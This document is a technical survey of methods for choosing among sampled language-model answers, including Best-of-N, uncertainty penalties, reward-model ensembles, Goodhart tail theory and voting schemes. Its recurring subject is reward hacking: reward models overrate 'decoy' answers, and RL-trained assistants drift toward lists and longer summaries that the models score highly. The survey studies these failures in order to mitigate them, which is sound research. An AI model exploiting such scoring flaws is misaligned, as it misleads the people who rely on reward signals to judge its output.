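On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the best method gave the score no weight and returned the most familiar answer. On BigBench-Hard at N = 512, this answer was right 22.1% of the time. The samples must therefore have included a right answer for at least about that share of questions, yet the reward model's top choice was right only 1.7% of the time. The highest scores were actively misleading, and giving the score a weight of even 0.2 halved accuracy.

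Yu and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to favour superficial signs of quality, such as long explanations, and that these signs dominated its scores on problems much harder than those it was trained on.

Lowering the score of unfamiliar answers can work well only if right answers tend to look more familiar than wrong ones. If ordinary wrong answers look as familiar as right ones, as in the first version of the decoy example, choosing by familiarity alone is right only about 30% of the time.

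One likely reason is formatting. The GSM8K prompt required the final number on a line with a special marker, and the paper's examples suggest that the penalty favours answers that comply. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On a different question, a short, right answer in the correct format rose from 976th to first. According to the appendix, most answers to easier problems contain the right number, but some break the format and the penalty filters these out. Part of the gain may therefore come from returning answers in the format the grader expects, which a simple format check could also achieve.

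### What the predictor should learn

In a separate test on GSM8K, Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialised network, as in the original curiosity technique.

| Weight on unfamiliarity | Reward-model features: best N, N = 512 | Random features: best N, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9%, 71.2% | 78.9%, 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 80.3%, 76.0% | 78.5%, 72.1% |
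| 0.8 | 82.1%, 81.0% | 78.1%, 74.9% |
| 1 | 81.3%, 79.8% | 77.0%, 72.9% |

Random features slightly reduced the decline at N = 512, but they never improved on the peak of plain Best-of-N. Prediction error seems to be useful only when the features carry information about the task. A reward model's features reflect properties such as the structure of a solution, while a random network's features may vary just as much with differences that don't matter.

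Predictors with the reward model's own structure had about half the training error of simpler ones but led to lower accuracy at the largest N (78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82%). A very capable predictor can also reproduce the features of unusual answers, in which case its error no longer identifies them. Training error is therefore a poor guide to how well the penalty will work, which makes the design hard to tune without labels.

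Final accuracy also depended on which layer the features came from. On 100 problems with 100 answers each, it rose from 77% with the second layer to 84% with the tenth. The exact size of that gain is uncertain because there were so few problems.

### A theory with strong assumptions

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats Best-of-N in a simplified model. Each answer is a point in a space with many dimensions, drawn from a normal distribution. True quality depends only on certain familiar directions, and the score is exactly right about those. All of the score's error comes from the remaining, unfamiliar directions. In this model, Best-of-N achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible gain in quality:

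1 / √(1 + ρ²)

where ρ is the spread of the score's error divided by the spread of true quality. If the two spreads are equal, the fraction is 71%. With caution, the loss stays below a constant while the best possible gain grows like √(2 log N), so the fraction approaches 100%.

In the model, quality under Best-of-N never falls as N rises, as in Gao and colleagues' calculation with normally distributed noise. The model therefore leaves out the problem that caution is meant to solve. It also rules out answers that are good because they are unusual, since true quality does not depend on the unfamiliar directions.

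The proof also uses a different predictor from the main experiments. It learns a random target, the version that did poorly on GSM8K, and trains only on answers confined to the familiar directions. In the experiments, the predictor trained on the base model's own answers. In the simplified model, those answers can vary in every direction, so a linear predictor trained on them would learn every direction and have no error left to use as a penalty.

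The constant can also be large. With 100 unfamiliar directions and all spreads equal to 1, the bound on the loss is about 10, while the best possible gain at N = 512 is about 3. Actual performance could be much better than this bound, because most of the penalty would be about the same for every answer and so would not affect which one is chosen.

### Penalising disagreement between reward models

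An older way to find unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores in three ways:

- the average score,
- the lowest score, or
- the average score minus a multiple of the variance.

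Suppose four of the five models give a decoy a score of 1.0 and the fifth gives it 0.2, while all five give right answers 0.7. The decoy's average is 0.84, so it still wins under the first rule. It loses under the second because its lowest score is 0.2. Its variance is 0.10, so it loses under the third only if the multiple is above about 1.4.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate one formula:

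-β × log(average of exp(-r_i / β))

where r_i is the score from the i-th model. This approaches the average for large β and the lowest score as β goes to zero. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β, and exactly so if the scores follow a normal distribution. Five models give only a rough estimate of the variance, with a typical error of 71%. The approximation also breaks down for small β. At β = 0.05 it gives the decoy a negative score, although no model scored it below 0.2.

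Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter base model and up to 12,500 samples, and treated the scores of a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. In their main test, with reward models of 44 million parameters, neither of the conservative rules showed any overoptimisation, but averaging the models' scores did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With 12,500 samples, ensembles improved true quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five models.

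### Errors that every model shares

If all five models give the decoy a score of 1.0, its average and lowest scores are both 1.0 and the variance is zero, so all three rules return it.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much the reward models in an ensemble need to differ. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. With the largest reward models, Best-of-N summaries chosen by the average score of five separately pretrained models had a win rate of 90% against the base model, compared with 87.3% for five models with the same pretraining and 85.3% for a typical single model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of their errors.

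Unlike Coste and colleagues, they found that the average usually did as well as the more conservative rules, and that taking the lowest score was generally worse. However, they tested at most 64 samples, and rare decoys do less damage at that scale. They also used human preferences, which can carry consistent biases, unlike random label noise.

The clearest failures came from reinforcement learning, which can move a model much further from its starting point than Best-of-N with a few dozen samples. About half of the trained assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Separately pretrained reward models all gave higher scores for these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the models in an ensemble can give usefully different scores near the boundary between good and bad answers, but may all make the same mistake on answers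 far from their training data.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that correlated errors limit averaging just as they limit panels of language-model judges. If the average correlation φ between two models' errors is 0.5, averaging five models cuts the variance of the error only to 60% of a single model's, and even unlimited models cut it only to 50%. If each of k models has an error with variance σ², the expected disagreement between them is

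σ² × (1 - φ) × (k - 1) / k

so it shrinks as the errors become more alike. Disagreement is therefore lowest when averaging helps least.

No analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. If every model overrates lists by 0.3, the scores are the same as if lists really were 0.3 better and the models were right about them. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence of quality. A single stronger judge may not be enough. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in its verdicts looks just like an error shared by all the models.

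Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple reached a similar conclusion for models trained with a KL penalty. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), they prove that as an ensemble of reward models grows, training on its average score yields a true quality that approaches the result of training on the average over all possible reward models of that kind. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble reproduces the bias more exactly.

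A result about random network distillation suggests why disagreement and caution with random features have similar weaknesses. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error against a random target equals the variance across an ensemble. In this idealised case, the variance depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. It can therefore show that an answer is unlike the training data, but not that the labels favoured the wrong kind of answer. Real networks have finite width and learn features from the labels, so the equality may not hold.

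Other methods measure unfamiliarity during training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose reward-model features lie far from those of the language model's usual answers, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains the reward model to estimate its own uncertainty and uses the estimates to weight each score. Both report less reward hacking, but in reinforcement learning, so their results are weaker evidence about choosing among fixed samples.

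Caution has one advantage over an ensemble when the reward models share errors, because it can penalise an unusual answer that they all overrate. It gives no protection when the overrated answer looks ordinary. For example, if 8% of the answers used to train a predictor were lists, it would probably give a list little or no penalty.

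## Adjusting caution to the spread of scores on each prompt

InferenceTimePessimism uses the same level of caution, β, for every prompt, but in the decoy example the best β was 0.158 on the original prompt and about 0.023 or lower on the harder one. Hsu and colleagues propose Best-of-Tails, which sets the level of caution for each prompt from the scores near the top of the batch. The idea draws on earlier proofs that rare, very large errors in a score can cancel all the benefit of choosing answers by that score.

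### Why the largest errors matter most

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a simple model in which

score = true quality + error

and the error is independent of quality. They ask what happens to the average quality of answers that score above a threshold t as t rises, which resembles raising N under Best-of-N.

The outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the chance of an error above x shrinks as x grows. A tail is heavy if this chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove two results, both for quality with a finite average:

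- Suppose that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of one above t, tends to zero, as it does for normally distributed errors. If quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected answers then grows without limit.
- Suppose instead that the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stricter sense), and that quality's tail is thinner by a factor of more than t^p, for some p above 1. The average quality of the selected answers then returns to that of the base model.

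They call the second outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, because selection ends up useless but not harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call useless selection the "weak" form of the law and harmful selection the "strong" form, and prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal.

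*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier forum post by Thomas and Kwa, explains the difference by looking at the most likely way to reach a very high score. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and error, and that they must add up to 10. If both have densities proportional to exp(-x²/2), a split of 5 and 5 is e^25 times as likely as 10 and 0, so very high scores usually come with high quality. If both have densities proportional to exp(-√x), a split of 10 and 0 is 3.7 times as likely as 5 and 5, so nearly all of a very high score comes from either quality or error alone. It nearly always comes from error if error has the heavier tail.

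For answers that are either right (quality 1) or wrong (quality 0), the calculation is short. An answer that scores s has an error of s - 1 if it is right and s if it is wrong. If h is the density of the error, the odds that the answer is right are therefore

(odds for a random answer) × h(s - 1) / h(s)

The table applies this to a base model that is right 30% of the time. The Laplace distribution has an exponential tail, and the tail of Student's t with three degrees of freedom falls like 1/x³. All three distributions have a scale of 1.

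| Score s | Right, normal error | Right, Laplace error | Right, Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 54% | 57% |
| 5 | 97% | 54% | 48% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 54% | 39% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 54% | 31% |

*Whether or Where?* proves that these three patterns hold generally when quality has an upper limit. As N grows, Best-of-N approaches the best possible quality with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and returns to the base model's average with heavy-tailed ones. If half the answers are right and the error follows Student's t, accuracy peaks at N = 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and about 23 with five. Adding even a very rare heavy-tailed component to a normal error eventually brings quality back to the average. However, the decline can be too slow to notice. In simulations with 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512.

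A KL penalty does not prevent the problem. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy that returns answers scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead returns answers scoring above a million one time in 100,000, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed score, the average can rise by any amount while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

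### Why light tails are not enough

Real reward models seem to have light-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were close to a normal distribution. They also searched for high-scoring text and found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But Llama was so unlikely to write it that returning it 1% of the time would take 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) also found that the upper tails of scores closely matched a normal distribution across various prompts and models.

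If the errors were also independent of quality, more samples would never reduce average quality. But Gao and colleagues saw average quality fall, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because real errors depend on quality.

Kwa and colleagues give an example of how easily the gains from selection can stop growing. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Scores for answers with quality between -1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and scores for all other answers have no error. If the errors followed the same normal distribution for every answer, the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold would grow without limit as the threshold rose. Here it levels off, because nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, the base model's average, but it is actually 1, because the best of the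 mediocre answers need smaller errors to pass the threshold. With either limit, selection works much worse than it would if the scores of the best answers had the same errors as the rest.

Results can also fall below the base model's average when errors depend on answer quality. In *Whether or Where?*, this happens when errors are normally distributed but largest on the worst answers. In one simulation where quality fell, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example where large errors tend to accompany low quality and a lighter tail makes quality fall faster. The tail of the error distribution is therefore a reliable guide only if we also know something about how errors relate to quality.

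### How Best-of-Tails sets its caution

Best-of-Tails uses scores scaled so that the highest possible score is 1. For each prompt, the system does the following:

1. Draw N answers, score them and sort the scores from highest to lowest, so that r_1 is the highest.
2. Take the top K answers, where K is about √N, and calculate κ, the average over these answers of log( (1 - r_(K+1)) / (1 - r_i) ).
3. Set α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant for the whole task.
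4. Give each answer the weight (1 + (α - 1) × r / β)^(1/(α - 1)), and return one of the N answers at random in proportion to the weights.

The formula for κ is the Hill estimator, a standard way to measure the shape of a tail. κ is large when the top scores are much closer to the maximum than the next score down is. Hsu and colleagues set κ₀ to the median κ across prompts, which requires no labels.

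The weights come from a penalty called the Tsallis divergence, which changes from the KL divergence to the chi-squared divergence as α goes from 1 to 2. Near α = 1, the weight is exp(r/β), which gives Soft Best-of-N. At α = 2, the weight is 1 + r/β, which increases linearly with r, as in InferenceTimePessimism, but has no cut-off.

Here are two invented batches of nine answers, so that K = 3, with κ₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.1:

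| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Four highest scores | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 |
| κ | 1.39 | 0.17 |
| α | 1.73 | 1.25 |
| Top answer's weight relative to the fourth | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| The same under Soft Best-of-N | 33 times | 4.5 times |

The rule gives little weight to a wide gap in scores in batch A and more weight to a much narrower gap in batch B.

The choice of α also determines how much harm extra samples can do. With β = 0.01, an answer can become at most 101 times as likely as under the base model when α is 2, about 2,600 times when α is 1.5, and about 457,000 times when α is 1.25. So on prompts with a low α, the rule can behave almost like Best-of-N up to very large sample budgets.

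The estimate of κ has a typical error of about κ/√K, which is 35% of κ at N = 64 and 18% at N = 1,024. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate can be unreliable below about 50 samples, or when scores form several separate clusters, as they do in the decoy example.

### Two meanings of "heavy tail"

Hsu and colleagues call a prompt heavy-tailed if many of its answers score close to the maximum. In their model, the share of answers within a distance u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). The share within 0.1 of the maximum is 63% when κ = 5, which they would call a heavy tail, and only one in 100,000 when κ = 0.2, which they would call a light tail.

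Kwa and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" quite differently, to describe an error that occasionally takes enormous values. No score with a fixed maximum has a heavy tail in that sense. A prompt on which most answers score near the maximum also has no rare, extremely high scores. The proofs about heavy-tailed errors therefore give no reason to be more cautious on the prompts that Best-of-Tails treats as heavy-tailed.

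The measure also depends on knowing the maximum possible score, and many reward models don't have one. If the maximum were 2 instead of 1, the raw scores in batch A would give κ = 0.23 instead of 1.39. Using the median for κ₀ offsets part of this difference, because the median changes too. If a top score equals the maximum, as a decoy's does, the formula divides by zero.

### The trade-off between gain and distortion

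The case for adjusting caution in this way rests on a regret bound. Apart from a sampling error that shrinks quickly with N, the part of the bound that the selection rule controls is

ε × √C_s - gain

Here ε is again the root-mean-square error of the score, and C_s is the average density ratio of the returned answers. Hsu and colleagues call √C_s the distortion. The gain is the rise in average score over the base model. A stronger preference for high scores increases both the gain and the distortion.

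They compare exponential weights with straight-line ones at the same β. When many answers score near the maximum, they find that the distortion from exponential weights grows like 1/β², so the more cautious straight-line weights are better. When few answers score that high, they find that exponential weights are better because they achieve a larger gain.

The first of these findings comes from an invalid approximation. For large κ, Hsu and colleagues give the distortion under exponential weights as 1 + 1/(4β²κ). With κ = 100 and β = 0.1, that is 1.25, which would require an average density ratio of 1.56. But no answer's density ratio can exceed 1.03 in this case, because nearly all answers score close to the maximum and have similar weights. The error arises because the derivation expands the weights in powers of the gap 1 - r and drops the higher powers, although for large κ the average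 of every power shrinks at the same rate. In the full calculation at β = 0.1, exponential weights are better unless ε is above about 0.5, half the range of the score.

The second finding has a similar gap. When few answers score near the maximum, the two bounds differ only by terms proportional to κ³. The derivation includes the κ³ term for gain but omits the one for distortion. With both terms included, exponential weights are better if ε is smaller than β, and straight-line weights are better if ε is larger.

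In both cases, then, the better rule depends on how large the score's errors are, which cannot be determined from the scores. Best-of-Tails could still work in practice, and Hsu and colleagues describe the formula for α as a heuristic.

### Experiments on mathematics, multiple choice and preferences

Hsu and colleagues compared Best-of-Tails with Best-of-N, Soft Best-of-N and their simplified version of InferenceTimePessimism. For mathematics and multiple choice, they used the same three datasets and four reward models as Huang and colleagues, with Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B as base models. They generated 4,096 answers to each question, drew batches of 1 to 1,024 from them, and averaged the results over ten trials.

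The experiment on preferences used 805 AlpacaFarm instructions, a base model with 1.4 billion parameters and 12,600 answers per instruction. Scores from a separate reward model trained on human preferences served as the true quality.

The paper presents its results as curves, without a table of accuracies. Best-of-N and Soft Best-of-N often rose and then fell. Best-of-Tails beat the other three rules on MATH with Mistral-7B and GEMMA-RM. It matched Best-of-N on MMLU with Llama-3-3B and LLAMA-RM, and ended close to the pessimistic rule on GSM8K with Gemma-2-2B and GEMMA-RM. On AlpacaFarm with LLAMA-RM, it kept its gains at large N, while Best-of-N lost some of its own.

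Hsu and colleagues also varied κ₀ from 0.001 to 5 on GSM8K, with β = 0.01 and N = 1,024. The rule behaved like Soft Best-of-N at large values and like the pessimistic rule at small ones. Values near the median did better than either extreme. They give no rule for choosing β.

These results show that a penalty between the two extremes can beat both, but they don't show that adjusting the penalty for each prompt helps. Testing that would have required comparing Best-of-Tails with a single intermediate α, such as 1.5, used on every prompt. *Whether or Where?* could not include Best-of-Tails in its own comparison, partly because the public scores it used had no known maximum.

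### Identical scores, opposite quality

Best-of-Tails assumes that the shape of the score distribution indicates whether the highest scores can be trusted. It may not, because two prompts can have the same distribution but differ in which scores go to right answers. Suppose that on both a decoy prompt and a hard problem, 69% of answers score 0.2, 30% score 0.7 and 1% score 1.0. On the decoy prompt, which is the earlier example, the answers that score 0.7 are right and those that score 1.0 are wrong. On the hard problem, the answers that score 0.7 are plausible but wrong, and only those that score 1.0 are right.

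| Rule | Success when the top 1% are decoys | Success when only the top 1% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, N = 10 | 88% | 10% |
| Best-of-N, N = 256 | 8% | 92% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.158 | 95% | 5% |
| Best-of-Tails at its most cautious (α = 2, very small β) | 59% | 3% |

The last two rows assume unlimited samples. The reward model ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one 98.6% of the time on the first prompt and every time on the second. But any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two prompts alike. It succeeds on the first when it returns an answer that scores 0.7 and on the second when it returns one that scores 1.0, so its two success rates cannot add up to more than 100%, and no estimate of the tail, however precise, can raise their average above 50%.

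Yano and colleagues also point out that Best-of-N keeps improving even when the scores as a whole have a heavy tail, if the most extreme scores belong to right answers. Their stopping rule assumes that the higher-scoring cluster of answers is the right one. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats a higher score as the goal and weighs it against the resources needed for more samples, so it does not address whether higher-scoring answers are right.

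The shape of the scores could still be informative for a particular reward model if that model makes more errors on prompts where many answers score near the maximum. A developer could check this by labelling the top-scored answers on a few hundred prompts as correct or incorrect and comparing their accuracy at high and low κ. The closest evidence is discouraging, since the tests on 13 reward models found that the spread of the top scores did not predict where capping N would help.

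## Keeping only answers that many samples agree on

When scores alone are not enough to distinguish a right answer from a decoy, one can also count how often the base model's samples reach each final answer. Ten solutions to a maths problem can be worded differently and still end in the same number.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, groups the N samples by final answer and returns the answer with the largest group, even if that group has less than half of the samples. It ignores the scores. Score-weighted voting adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the highest total, so a common answer with mediocre scores can lose to a rarer one with good scores. Some versions transform the scores first, for example to give high ones extra weight.

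### Voting settles on the commonest answer

As the number of samples N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the base model gives it. Voting therefore eventually returns the most common answer (the mode) every time, whether or not it is right. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier" for this reason. If the most common answer is more probable than another by a margin Δ, the chance that the other gets at least as many votes is at most exp(-NΔ²/2).

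*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from AVERITEC, a set of claims to fact-check. GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on one claim 67% of the time, so voting gets it right with enough samples. On another claim, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so voting with enough samples settles on the wrong verdict.

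When some prompts are easy and others are hard, average accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. Suppose every prompt has two possible answers. The model is right 85% of the time on easy prompts, which make up 60% of the total, and 40% of the time on the rest, which are hard.

| Samples per prompt | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
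| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 61% |

Voting settles in fewer samples when the most common answer leads by a wider margin. After five samples, accuracy on the easy prompts can rise only a little more, while accuracy on the hard prompts can still fall a lot. If the hard prompts had the wider margin, average accuracy could fall first and recover later.

When a rise and fall does occur, and a share α of prompts is easy, with accuracy p₁ on easy prompts and p₂ on hard ones, Chen and colleagues show that the best number of samples is about

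2 × log( α(2p₁ - 1) / ((1 - α)(1 - 2p₂)) ) / log( p₂(1 - p₂) / (p₁(1 - p₁)) )

This gives 5.2 in the example. (The paper reverses the condition on α for a rise and then a fall, but the formula is right.) In the paper's experiments with GPT-3.5, voting performance on AVERITEC rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000, even when the model first filtered out answers it judged wrong. On high-school physics questions, performance rose and then fell with plain voting, but fell and then rose with filtered voting.

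With more than two possible answers, the accuracy of voting can rise and then fall as samples are added, even on a single prompt. If each sample has a 30% chance of being the right answer and a 35% chance of being one particular wrong answer, and the remaining samples all differ from each other, voting is right 30% of the time with one sample, about 42% with ten and about 2% with 1,000.

Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared one sample with a vote among 64 samples on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for a Qwen model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for a Llama model, both with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Even among the questions with the most agreement, Qwen's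 most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%.

When models reason at length, their wrong answers match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. With the smaller model on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. However, reasoning also reduced by a factor of 2.7 the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

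As samples are added, voting accuracy approaches the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026) report in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this usually happens within a few dozen samples. When the vote is wrong, the right answer is often still among the samples. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition-maths questions to three reasoning models. A vote of 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and in 43% of the cases where it was wrong, at least one sample had the right answer.

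### Discarding rare answers before using the score

Best-of-Majority, which Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) propose in *Best-of-Majority*, tries to recover such answers by using the score only on answers that recur. For each prompt, the system does the following:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and group those with the same final answer.
2. Discard every group whose share of the samples is below a threshold τ.
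3. Score the remaining groups and return the k final answers with the highest scores.

The system may submit k answers, and only the best of them counts. The rules in earlier sections submit one answer (k = 1). Like caution, this method assumes that scores are less reliable for answers the base model rarely gives.

In the decoy example, suppose the ordinary wrong samples (69%, scoring 0.2) all give the same answer, the right samples (30%, scoring 0.7) all agree, and the decoys (1%, scoring 1.0) all give different answers.

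| Rule | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Best-of-N | 88% | 37% | 0% |
| Score-weighted voting | 63% | 96% | 100% |
| Best-of-Majority, τ = 5% | 88% | 100% | 100% |

Voting fails because the most common answer is wrong, and Best-of-N fails because it returns a decoy. With up to 20 samples, a 5% threshold excludes nothing, so Best-of-Majority behaves like Best-of-N. From 21 samples on, an answer must appear at least twice to meet the threshold. This rules out every decoy and raises the success rate from 82% to 99%. Score-weighted voting also works, because the right answer's total gains an average of 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21 per sample, while the common wrong answer's total gains 0.69 × 0.2 = 0.14.

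Counting matching answers can also distinguish the two prompts with identical scores from the end of the previous section. The top-scoring 1% of samples were decoys on the first prompt and the only right answers on the second. If the decoys all differ and the right answers all agree, keeping only answers that appear in at least 0.5% of 1,000 samples, or 5 times, succeeds almost every time on the first prompt and 97% of the time on the second.

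This depends on the decoys giving different answers. If they all gave the same answer, that answer would pass any threshold below 1% once N was large.

### When the right answer is rare

Now suppose the right answer appears in only 0.5% of samples, with 1% decoys as before and 98.5% ordinary wrong answers. With many samples, a 5% threshold always discards the right answer, so Best-of-Majority always fails. Best-of-N does a little better, peaking at 15% accuracy when N = 81. Without decoys, Best-of-N would be right 99% of the time with 1,000 samples, so the threshold lowers accuracy most when the score is reliable.

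Lowering the threshold to 0.375% raises success to about 97% with 10,000 samples, as long as the decoys all differ from one another. If the decoys were all the same answer, that answer would be twice as common as the right one, and any threshold that removed it would also remove the right answer.

A threshold that is slightly too high can make extra samples harmful. Suppose each sample has a 4% chance of giving the right answer, an answer must appear in at least 5% of samples to be kept, and the score always ranks the right answer first. The chance of selecting the right answer is 56% with 20 samples, when it must appear only once, and 20% with 21, when it must appear twice. With 1,000 samples the chance is about 7%, and it approaches zero as more are added.

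### What the guarantee requires

Di and colleagues assume that each prompt has exactly one best answer. The coverage C of a policy that always returns it is then 1 divided by the probability that the base model gives it. They set τ to 3/(4C), three quarters of that probability, and prove that the regret is at most

ε_opt + 2√C × ε / √k + 5C × exp(-N / (32C))

Here ε_opt is the size of the score's error on the best answer, and ε is again the square root of the average squared error. The last term covers the risk that the sample frequencies are misleading, and it goes to zero as N grows.

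The middle term comes from a limit on how wrong the score can be on the surviving answers. If the frequencies are accurate enough, every surviving answer has a probability of at least 1/(4C), so an error of e on one of them adds at least e²/(4C) to the average squared error. That average is ε², so e can be at most 2√C × ε. If the system submits k answers, their contributions together can't exceed ε², so at least one of them has an error of at most 2√(C/k) × ε.

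The Best-of-Majority paper also proves that no method can guarantee a regret below the order of ε_opt + √C × ε / √k when C is at least 2k. For k = 1, this is the √C × ε limit that InferenceTimePessimism reaches, and well-tuned Best-of-N comes close to it when there is a single right answer. The advantage of Best-of-Majority for k = 1 is therefore that its bound holds at large N, not that it beats Best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

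With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and k = 1, the middle term is 0.063, and the last term falls below 0.01 after about 2,700 samples. In the decoy example, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing, although the rule almost always succeeds.

According to the paper, performance under Best-of-Majority does not degrade as N grows. The paper's formal definition of "scaling-monotonic" is weaker. It requires only that, for a given C and k, the regret stays below any chosen level if the score is accurate enough and N is large enough.

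Voting does not meet even this definition, with or without weights. Suppose the score is perfect, the best answer has a quality of 1 and a probability of 10%, and another answer has a quality of 0.5 and a probability of 40%. Their weighted totals average 0.1 and 0.2 per sample, so score-weighted voting chooses the worse answer given enough samples.

To set the threshold as the theorem requires, a developer has to know how often the base model gives the right answer to each prompt. A threshold that is too high can discard the right answer, while one that is too low lets in rarer answers whose scores may be less accurate.

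### Experiments with Best-of-Majority

Di and colleagues tested the rule with Qwen3-4B as the base model and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. They drew 2,000 samples per problem on GSM8K and 500 per problem on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, a difficult school competition. They scored each group by averaging its members' scores. The table shows accuracy when the system submits one answer.

| Rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
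|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 82.7% | 86.4% | 36.7% |
| Best-of-N | 83.6% | 83.6% | 53.3% |
| Best-of-Majority, τ = 0.5% | 85.3% | 86.8% | 53.3% |
| Best-of-Majority, τ = 1.5% | 86.2% | 87.4% | 50.0% |

The higher threshold did better on the two easier sets and worse on AIME, where right answers are probably rarer. The AIME results move in steps of 3.3 points, so the set probably has only 30 problems, and the results for different thresholds differ by only one or two problems. The gap between Best-of-N and voting on AIME is much larger.

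Discarding answers is more likely to hurt with ten submissions than with one. On AIME, the 0.5% threshold solved 70.0% of problems and Best-of-N solved 73.3%.

In a separate test on AIME with 100 to 2,000 samples, Best-of-N tended to get worse as N grew. Best-of-Majority did not get significantly worse, and it beat both other rules from 200 samples on. Its threshold was 1.5% at N = 100 and 0.5% for larger N, so the setting was not quite constant across the test.

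### Other ways to combine counts and scores

A fixed threshold treats a group just below it as worthless. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, test a gentler rule called pessimistic verification, which returns the final answer with the highest value of

average score - 0.5 × log N / (n + 1)

where n is the number of samples that give the answer. The penalty shrinks as copies accumulate. In the example with 0.5% right answers, five copies among 1,000 samples lose to the ordinary wrong answer, but 50 copies among 10,000 win. A decoy that keeps recurring will eventually get through in the same way.

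With 32 samples from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, this rule was right on 69.1% of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 68.8% for score-weighted voting, 66.6% for plain voting and 60.8% for Best-of-N. Scoring the samples added only about 2% to the computation, because the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters.

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reverses the two steps. Its method draws thousands of small random subsets from the N samples, often of size √N, takes the top-scored answer from each, and returns the most common of these. A wrong answer with a top score is selected from every subset it appears in, but if several different wrong answers score highly, each is selected less often, so the correct answer can still be the most common.

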